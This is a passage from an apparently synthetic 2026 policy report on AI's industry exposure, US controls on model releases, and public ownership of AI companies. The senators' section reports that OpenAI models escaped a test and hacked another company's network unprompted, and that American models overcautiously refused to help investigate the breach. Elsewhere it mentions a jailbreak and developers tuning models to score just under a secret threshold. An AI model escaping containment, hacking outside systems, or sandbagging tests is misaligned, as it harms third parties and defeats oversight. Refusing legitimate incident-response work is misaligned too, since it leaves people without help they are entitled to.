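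In their data, retail companies had the most positive exposure and health companies among the most negative. When they converted their share-price measure into scores for occupations, existing task-based exposure scores explained less than 2% of the variation. This makes sense because a task score measures only whether AI could speed up the work, while a share price also depends on whether the company or its customers would keep the savings.

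Share prices contain some information about what companies will do. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that companies whose shares moved more with AI later increased their capital spending faster, but not their research spending. Evidence about particular news is weaker. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied about 30 companies around announcements in early 2026 and found that sellers of older technology services did 2.6 percentage points worse than the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

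### Nine industries compared

The table rates how much AI could affect each industry's work and market value, for better or worse. Its security ratings show how much harm an AI-assisted attack or a cut in supplies could do to the industry and the people who rely on it. An asterisk marks a rating based mainly on judgement. Every security rating has one, because there is no common scale for comparing the harm from a stolen file with the harm from a power cut.

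| Industry | Work | Market value | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | High: programming is among the main uses of AI | High: shares fell over 26%, then recovered unevenly | High*: one flaw in PHP threatened much of the web |
| Customer service | High: AI raised support agents' productivity by 14% to 15% | Medium*: often a department of a larger company | Low*: an outage rarely endangers anyone |
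| Banking and insurance | High: most work is processing information | Medium*: financial-services shares fell after a Claude update | High*: banks depend on each other's payments |
| Legal and professional services | High*: mostly reading, drafting and analysis | High: legal data companies fell 13% to 18% in a day | Medium*: firms hold their clients' secrets |
| Media and advertising | High*: models can produce text and images | High: Omnicom fell 11.2% in a day | Medium*: Iranian operators published articles by invented journalists |
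| Health | Medium*: AI can draft notes but can't nurse a patient | Medium*: shares did worse when AI use grew faster | High*: an attack can delay treatment |
| Energy and utilities | Low*: much of the work is physical | Medium*: data centres raise demand for power | High*: homes and hospitals need electricity |
| Semiconductors | Medium*: AI helps more with design than with running a factory | High: Nvidia fell 17% in a day | High*: a few companies make the best chips |
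| Defence | Medium*: AI speeds up planning but not most physical work | Low*: governments are the main customers | High*: rivals attack its networks, and errors can kill |

Eisfeldt and Schubert (2025) found in *Generative AI and Finance* that financial occupations are highly exposed to generative AI, which directly supports the rating for work in banking. The ratings for physical work are consistent with *The Jagged Global Economy*, where jobs that need strength and stamina have the lowest scores.

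Utilities and customer service rank in opposite order on work exposure and security exposure because task scores depend on what an industry's employees do, while security exposure depends on who relies on the industry. For example, a power company with a million customers might have 800 employees who maintain equipment and score 0.1, and 200 who work in offices and score 0.6. Its average score would be only 0.2, but an attacker who disabled its control system could cut off power to a million homes, which couldn't quickly switch to another grid.

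Customer-service agents work almost entirely with words on a screen or over the phone, which makes their work easy to hand to AI. If a retailer's support line fails for a day, customers are annoyed but mostly safe. The main danger is with agents who can reset passwords or move money, because an attacker may use AI to impersonate a customer and trick them. The harm depends on what the account protects, so a bank's support line needs much more protection than a shoe shop's.

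Banking is highly exposed to AI in both its work and its security because its product is largely information. The records that AI can read and summarise are also what an attacker would want to steal or alter. Replacing clerks with a model can add to the security risk because the bank then depends on the model's supplier. The effect on banks' market value is harder to predict because AI could cut their costs but could also help customers find better rates elsewhere.

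The market ratings are least reliable for industries where most of the work is done by companies that are not listed on the stock exchange. Most law firms are owned by their partners and have no traded shares, so the fall in February reflects what investors expected for companies that sell to lawyers. Law firms could even benefit if AI makes their research cheaper. Chipmakers have a high market rating because their sales depend on other companies' AI spending. Their rating has little to do with whether AI could do their engineers' jobs.

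Averages also hide large differences within an industry. A subsidy for software companies in 2026 would have gone to Palo Alto Networks as well as Intuit. Governments can target support for particular workers or protection for particular systems more easily than help for a whole industry.

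## Government control over model releases

A bank or a power company can strengthen its own defences, but it can't decide when a model that is good at hacking goes on sale. In 2026 the US government tried to influence that timing, mostly through measures that relied on developers' consent. The main exception came in June, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

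The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (5 May 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the government examine their models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, coordinates these reviews and checks for cyber attack risks, other potential misuse and wider threats to national security.

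The White House also drafted an executive order that month but abandoned it. Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a summary by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education.

President Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

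1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cyber security agency, design a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

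The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long the partners' stage can last. The public may therefore wait much longer than 30 days. For example, if a developer finishes a model on 1 September, the government examines it until 1 October, and the partners then have exclusive access for six weeks, the public gets it in mid-November. The partners' stage resembles what Anthropic had already done with Project Glasswing.

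Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or any other required permission to develop or release a model. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden compare the order with the voluntary testing commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. They note that developers that don't take part face no penalty, but may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cyber security resources.

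The process is weaker than the one OpenAI has asked Congress for, which would have compulsory tests and published findings. Under the June order, a developer can decline the test, and the government doesn't have to publish the results.

Keeping the test and its threshold secret has some advantages. A published test would show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy makes it hard for developers to plan releases, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats rival companies alike.

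The threshold also depends only on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI's agreements with developers are broader, but they are voluntary too.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for flaws in existing software, with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. That could save a lot of time for maintainers such as PHP's, who have to sort through many useless reports.

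The order does less about the shortage of people to write patches. It directs budget officials to look for grant money for AI that detects flaws, though AI has already made detection much easier. It also directs CISA to help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This may be one of the order's more useful provisions, because those organisations have few specialists.

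### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to a letter that five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to the administration on 3 August.

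The department relied on its export control powers. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is probably how the order could apply to Anthropic's staff. The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. According to the senators, the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around some of a model's safeguards.

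Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. It then negotiated privately with the department. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Access returned around 1 July.

The June executive order, which Trump had signed only ten days earlier, did not prevent any of this. It says only that the new testing process doesn't authorise a licence, and it leaves intact the powers agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The promise not to create a licence therefore protects developers much less than it seems to.

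Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. An American criminal can use a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards as easily as a foreign one can, but the order applied only to foreigners. It protected against Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A rule designed for this kind of danger would require the developer to fix the flaw or block the affected requests, and would set a test for restoring access.

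The department had a reasonable case for acting without notice, because attackers could have looked for the jailbreak if the department had announced it and given Anthropic a week to respond. But that risk justifies a few days of secrecy at most, and it doesn't explain why the public still had no full account after the models returned. Any model's safeguards may have some narrow weakness, so if one is enough to justify a suspension, officials could suspend almost any model.

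The history between the government and Anthropic makes the secrecy more troubling. In August a federal judge ruled that the government had acted against Anthropic earlier in the year to punish it for public criticism. The senators' account contains no evidence that the June order was also a punishment, and the administration restricted an OpenAI model two weeks later, which suggests that it was worried about more than one company. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the administration gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request because the models differed or because of the companies' relations with the White House.

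### GPT-5.6 and the private rulebook

In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI restricted public access on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 became partly available again. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 in July. The senators mention discussions between the two sides but no legal order, so the restriction seems to have depended on OpenAI's agreement.

That agreement may not have been entirely voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose two products overnight. A hypothetical developer that stands to gain $1 billion by releasing a month early would normally refuse a polite request to wait. It would agree if it thought refusing carried a large enough risk of an order that would cost it more than $1 billion. The senators seem to have suspected this kind of pressure, because they asked whether officials had demanded changes to models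 while raising the possibility of export controls.

The government restricted both companies' models before the process called for in the June executive order was ready, since the 60 days ran until 1 August. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House, and a voluntary framework emerged. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI developers were unhappy about its secrecy. Their concern is reasonable, because a small company that doesn't know the rules can't tell investors when its model will go on sale, while its largest competitors have discussed those rules with the officials who apply them.

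### The senators' objections

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent the August letter. They complained that officials had acted case by case, under unpublished standards, and without keeping Congress informed. They did not object to restricting dangerous models. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's network without anyone telling them to, and the senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about such abilities.

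Their nine questions outline a proper process. They asked which laws the administration would use, which officials would decide, and whether independent experts could take part in the tests. They also wanted companies to have notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. One question was how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk, the distinction that mattered most in the Fable 5 case.

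The senators' main economic argument is that unpredictable controls push customers towards Chinese models. A hospital or a foreign ministry that builds its systems on an American model needs to know that the model will remain available. The argument is plausible, and the June suspension gave every foreign customer a reason to keep an alternative ready.

The senators' evidence for this is weaker. They point out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. Unless something else explains the rise, it suggests investors expected the developer to gain customers, but investors are often wrong. The senators also mention that the company OpenAI's models broke into had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model, because American ones refused to help with much of the work. That is a real drawback of overcautious safeguards, but the senators don't show that government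 pressure made the models so cautious, and developers have their own reasons to make models refuse requests that look like hacking. Records of customers cancelling contracts after 12 June would be much better evidence.

The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days and for Congress to write the rules into law. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet published with the June order, gives the administration's general defence of its approach. It argues that working "hand-in-hand" with companies balances innovation against security better than the Biden administration's "top-down" rules did, and that the government is not picking winners. The fact sheet predates the events that prompted the senators' complaints. Informal cooperation can be faster than a statute and easier to change as models improve,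 but it gives officials more room to favour one company over another.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump then asked the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX.

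The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. The companies also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This pledge was a response to recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems.

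Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law requires companies to follow it, and it sets no penalty for ignoring it. Its wording is also vague enough that a company could argue it had complied after doing very little. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset its client. The strongest legal threat is probably indirect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could pursue a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, though a company that openly abandoned the accord would not face this risk.

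People who signed or supported the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Alex Pascal, who runs a centre for the study of the internet and society, thinks this should happen now. He told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the costs of unsafe decisions. This is the externality argument for state involvement, and the accord does not shift those costs to the developers.

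Events at OpenAI that week support both sides. The day before the signing, the company halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Self-policing sometimes works, but it depends on executives heeding warnings. Public reports from an auditor would make such warnings harder to ignore.

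### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which American agencies must now call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads this Super Intelligence Force and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

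The Force's stated task is to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. He did not list testing models or approving releases among its tasks. A few days earlier, he had suggested that about ten people would oversee the accord, and the Force may be that group. If so, senior officials will supervise the companies' promises without any new legal power to enforce them.

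Putting Clayton's group in charge could still fix part of what the senators complained about by giving developers a single answer from the government. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models while the NSA and the Treasury were designing a voluntary process for the same kind of model. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead the group suggests that the White House sees frontier AI mainly as a security matter.

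### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has gone much further in law. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

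Under the EU's AI Act, a developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. But from 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

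The Act comes close to what the five senators want, because legislators wrote the duties and anyone can read them. It covers biological weapons and loss of control over a model as well as hacking. Its weak point is the threshold, which counts the calculations used in training but not the computing power a model uses when it answers. The American test, which measures what a model can do, is the better idea, though its secrecy makes it harder to trust.

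Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release by agreement with their developers. Levi and colleagues think this gives the British government a more established role than the June order gave the American one, although both arrangements are voluntary. The institute has published results, including its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, so companies and other governments can use them.

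China's controls are the closest to a licensing system. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The rules focus on content, such as material that threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. They apply to public services in mainland China, so they do less to control what a Chinese developer offers abroad, where it competes with American models.

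| Place | Which models | Before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Those above a secret level of cyber ability | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | None in the June order, but export controls can cut off foreigners |
| European Union | Mainly those that took the most computing power to train | Compulsory notice, tests and risk reduction | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
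| United Kingdom | Leading models whose developers agree | Voluntary tests | None for the institute |
| China | Public services that could influence opinion | Compulsory assessment and registration | Regulators can withhold registration |

The two leading countries, China and the United States, have barely begun to cooperate. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A few days later, Trump made clear that he wanted to go no further, because "we're leading".

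### Which effects drove the American measures

The official reasons are mainly about cyber security. The June order provides for testing models only for cyber ability, sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws and directs prosecutors to prioritize hacking with AI. The September accord singles out unintended hacking. The stated worry about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a gap in their safeguards, which at least concerns misuse.

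The order does not mention job losses or the risk of a financial crisis. It mentions community banks only as infrastructure to be protected from attacks, and its closest connection to finance is the Treasury's leading role. The senators also wrote almost entirely about security and competition with China, though they had good reason to raise other worries.

The official texts cite economic growth as a reason for government restraint. The order praises the investment that followed from lighter regulation. At the event on 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and praised the companies for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth". The wish to stay ahead of China is another reason for restraint, since any delay to an American model gives Chinese developers time to catch up. These concerns help explain why the administration still prefers voluntary agreements,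 even though it was alarmed enough to suspend two models.

The emphasis on cyber security is partly sensible. Holding a model back for 30 days gives defenders time to patch software, but it does almost nothing for a call-centre worker or for a lender who has financed too many data centres. Those problems need different tools, such as retraining or limits on bank lending, so leaving them out of release rules doesn't prove that officials ignore them. Leaving out biology is harder to defend, because a biological weapon could do more harm than most cyber attacks, and a test before release is one of the few chances to prevent a model from helping to make one.

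Public opinion explains the timing of the September accord better than any new evidence about cyber attacks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI down would be good, according to The Straits Times. Trump met the executives nine days after the poll ended, five weeks before the midterm elections. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow.

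The meeting also addressed voters' anger about data centres. Trump said the companies would support local schools or help reduce energy costs where they build. A signed accord and support for schools let him respond to both complaints without slowing the companies down.

The companies also had influence. MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, got some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times. These donations mean that the people asking for self-regulation had better access to Trump than the people who wanted AI to slow down. But they don't show that the money led to lighter rules, because Trump had opposed strict regulation of AI since returning to office.

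Congress could still pass the kind of public rules that the five senators asked for, although Trump could veto them.

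## Public funding and public ownership of AI companies

Governments use money to build chip factories and share the profits from AI, which rules on releasing models don't do. In return for funding, the United States has begun to take shares in companies that supply the AI industry, and several proposals from 2026 would extend this to the companies that develop frontier models.

### The stake in Intel

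In August 2025 the US government acquired 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The 9.9% stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder. Much of the money came from grants that Intel was already expecting, as Klaassen (2026) explains in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

The grants came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in America. Intel had received $2.2 billion and was due another $5.7 billion as it met its targets, plus $3.2 billion for making secure chips for the military. The government agreed to pay the remaining $8.9 billion in exchange for shares at $20.47 each. Intel therefore got no more public money than the grants had promised, but with fewer conditions. Taxpayers gained a valuable asset, while the government lost some of its power to make Intel build the factories the grants were meant to fund.

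The US government's stake in Intel has done very well as an investment. It was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That is still a paper profit of $32 billion, though the fall from the peak was more than twice what the government had paid. Intel also rose along with most other chip companies, so the profit is poor evidence that officials are good at choosing investments.

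### A portfolio of about 40 companies

By November 2026 the government had stakes in 40 companies, in industries from chips and critical minerals to quantum computers and nuclear energy. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counted 39 deals worth $27.7 billion by the end of July. The Commerce Department had announced 24 of them. By late October the count was 43 deals worth about $30 billion, including a 35% stake in a company competing for Venezuelan oil business.

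Other counts differ because not every deal involves ordinary shares. Some give the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later on agreed terms. Others give it a "golden share", which carries special powers such as a veto over certain decisions.

Nobody outside the government can easily check how the portfolio is doing. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the stakes appear in no budget document and no watchdog oversees them. Klaassen objects that these deals, unlike past bailouts, are bids for control rather than rescues, with no plan for selling the shares. Hillman told the Wall Street Journal that the government should track its investments but not judge them by financial returns alone. A stake in a mine could be worth keeping at a loss if it secured a supply of rare metals. But without published accounts, Congress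 can't tell how much that security costs.

### Funding without ownership

Governments still receive no shares in return for most of the public money they spend on AI. In November 2025 President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* told the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, which no company has, with AI models to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. Companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to take part, and they provide models that the government would struggle to build itself.

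The department announced more than $320 million for this kind of work in December 2025. Even counting the supercomputers it already owned, that is tiny compared with the roughly $740 billion that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The mission could still matter a great deal for science, because companies have little reason to pay for research whose results anyone can use.

The European Union is paying for computing power. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Private investors are supposed to provide much of the money. The programme could give European researchers and firms a local supplier, but its total cost would be about a twentieth of what the four American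 companies plan to spend this year.

China's government invests through state funds. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and in early 2025 it added an AI fund of 60 billion yuan. It also holds small stakes to gain control. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and got a seat on its board. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the power that comes with it, since the American government owns a tenth of Intel but has no board seat.

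### OpenAI's proposals

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which called for a public wealth fund. Such a fund is run by the government, holds shares for citizens and may pay them dividends. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses, according to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*. People who own no shares would then gain when AI made companies more profitable. The paper also suggested moving taxes from wages to company profits, capital gains and automated work.

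Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some critics thought the paper was meant to distract from regulation and called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A fund would leave OpenAI free to release what it likes, but that is a reason to add safety rules rather than to reject the fund.

A more specific offer became public in July. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of the company, and the talks were at an early stage. OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes. One idea was to put the shares into "Trump accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* adds that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act, which authorised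 the government's Intel stake, doesn't cover AI developers. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic saw the offer as a way to win favour with the administration.

Trump likes the general idea, and in June he described a scheme in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". He had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but 16 months later no such fund existed, according to Columbia Gorge News. By late November neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced a deal on the 5%. The accord that OpenAI signed in September covers audits and internal controls, not shares. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes grants the company has given to 14 outside projects on sharing the benefits of AI and preparing for its risks.

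### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI industry. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, so its existing owners would keep half of the company.

The bill applies to any company with over $200 million in annual sales from large AI models, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. That would be extremely hard for a company that uses AI in nearly every product.

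A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission's representatives on company boards could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, even if other shareholders lost money. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block decisions but couldn't pass its own alone.

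The tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. If investors put $10 billion into a company, the fund would own half of the enlarged company, so it would gain $5 billion without paying anything, at the expense of existing private shareholders. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead, which would add to the debt that already worries central banks.

Sanders argues that companies trained AI on everyone's books, songs and conversations, so everyone should share in the proceeds. Critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reply that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil the state already owned (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). Sanders's argument is reasonable for model developers, but it doesn't justify giving the public half of a company that makes cooling equipment or chips. It also supports paying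 writers and artists in particular, which the bill doesn't do.

The bill has one sponsor and has not advanced since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Sanders could reintroduce it with Democrats in control of both houses, but many of them may not support it, and Trump could veto it. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said that OpenAI's Sam Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the plan.

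### What each American would receive

Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in April. A 5% government stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The government would have to sell the shares to pay this out, so it could do so only once. If it kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each American would get about $6 a year.

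The table applies the same 5% payout to larger funds. It values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion, based on its share price on 4 December.

| What the fund owns | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $151 billion | $7.6 billion | $22 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $76 billion | $220 |
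| Half of all companies covered by the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund at $7 trillion and promises everyone a payment of over $1,000. Paying $1,000 to 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, nearly all of the $350 billion from the fund's 5% payout. That would leave only about $10 billion a year for health care, education and housing, which the bill also mentions.

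It is also doubtful that the fund could pay out 5%. Sanders says the fund would keep its shares and pay Americans from the dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies pay the same dividend on every share of the same kind, so to pay the fund $350 billion they would have to pay their private owners another $350 billion. The $700 billion total is close to what the four largest investors in data centres plan to spend this year. Anthropic would have to pay about $108 billion of that, more than its annual revenue of $68 billion at the third quarter's rate.

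Large American companies typically pay dividends of little more than 1% of their value. At 1%, the Sanders fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 per person. Payments could rise a lot if AI companies became very profitable, but they would probably start far below $1,000.

The payments would also be unpredictable. Alaska's fund holds many kinds of investment, yet its payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 the next year. A fund that held only AI shares would be riskier. If those shares fell by 45%, as in the Bank of England's scenario, even a 5% payout would drop from $1,030 to about $570.

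A small dividend still has some value as insurance. If AI took many people's jobs while making its owners rich, the payments would grow just when people needed them. But $1,000 a year would not replace a salary. Amodei has written that large, permanent job losses would probably require long-term income support for many people, and has suggested taxing relevant companies or capital gains to pay for it.

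### Owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in an AI developer loses money when it delays the developer's product. Suppose officials hold back a model for three months and this lowers the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%. The government loses $5 billion if it owns 5% of the company and $50 billion if it owns half.

This loss shouldn't change the decision if officials count every effect. In the opening hypothetical case, releasing a model a month early earns the developer $1 billion and imposes an expected $2 billion of harm on other people. A government with half the shares would get $500 million of the gain, much less than the harm. But a fall in the share price would be visible the next day, whereas the harm is a 1% chance of a disaster. Voters who receive dividends would notice the fall too.

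The timing of OpenAI's offer illustrates this conflict. The offer became public on 2 July, while the White House was still deciding when the company could release GPT-5.6 widely. There is no evidence that the offer affected that decision. But if the government had already owned the shares, officials would have increased their value by clearing the model, and rivals would have had reason to doubt the officials' impartiality.

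One proposed solution is for the government to hold passive shares, as it does at Intel, where it has no board seat and must vote with the directors on most matters. This limits political interference, but the government still profits when the company does well, so it still has a reason to regulate gently. Passive shares also don't give the government the power to stop harmful decisions, which is the main benefit Sanders wants.

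Another solution is to let an independent fund hold the shares, so that the officials who test models do not manage the money. Under the Sanders bill, the president could remove the fund's commissioners only for misconduct or poor performance, though the Supreme Court has weakened this kind of protection at other agencies. An independent fund would help, but the president and Congress would still care about the payments to voters, and they control the testers' budgets and jobs.

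Research on public utilities suggests the worry is justified. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro compared how publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States complied with clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be punished. Governments owned those facilities entirely, so the effect of a 5% stake would probably be much smaller.

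The federal government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. For a profitable AI developer, a passive 5% stake would add only modestly to that interest. Unequal ownership is more dangerous. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it could profit by delaying Anthropic's models. Including OpenAI's rivals, as OpenAI wants, would reduce this bias, but the government would still have a reason to protect established companies from new ones.

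Norway limits the conflict by spreading its money widely. Its oil fund, now worth more than $2 trillion, invests abroad and can't hold more than 10% of the voting shares in a company. If a fund has 2% of its money in a developer whose shares fall by 10%, it loses 0.2% of its value. OpenAI's proposed fund would be safer than the Sanders fund in this respect because it would own many kinds of business.

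Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, shares Senator Elizabeth Warren's fear that a government with shares in AI companies would have a reason to rescue them. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout, but Congress could still pay for one with other money. Some critics would prefer to tax AI companies, which would raise money without making the government an owner. But a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that is losing money, even though its shares may already be worth a great deal.

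### A single state-run project

Some people want the state to lead the development of advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Under its plan, the government would direct private companies rather than replace them, giving leading AI and data centre companies long-term contracts and funding. Others have imagined merging the leading laboratories into one national project.

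The main argument for a single project is security. One organisation with military protection might be harder for spies to steal from than several companies. It would not have to release a model early to stop customers switching to a rival, so it could spend longer on safety tests. Elected leaders would control a technology that could decide wars, and the public would own the results.

Much of this case depends on having no competitor abroad. A project to beat China to AGI would face the same pressure to hurry as a company does, and might add to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would treat such a project as a threat and might respond with sabotage. China is also likely to speed up its own work if it thinks the United States wants a decisive military advantage.

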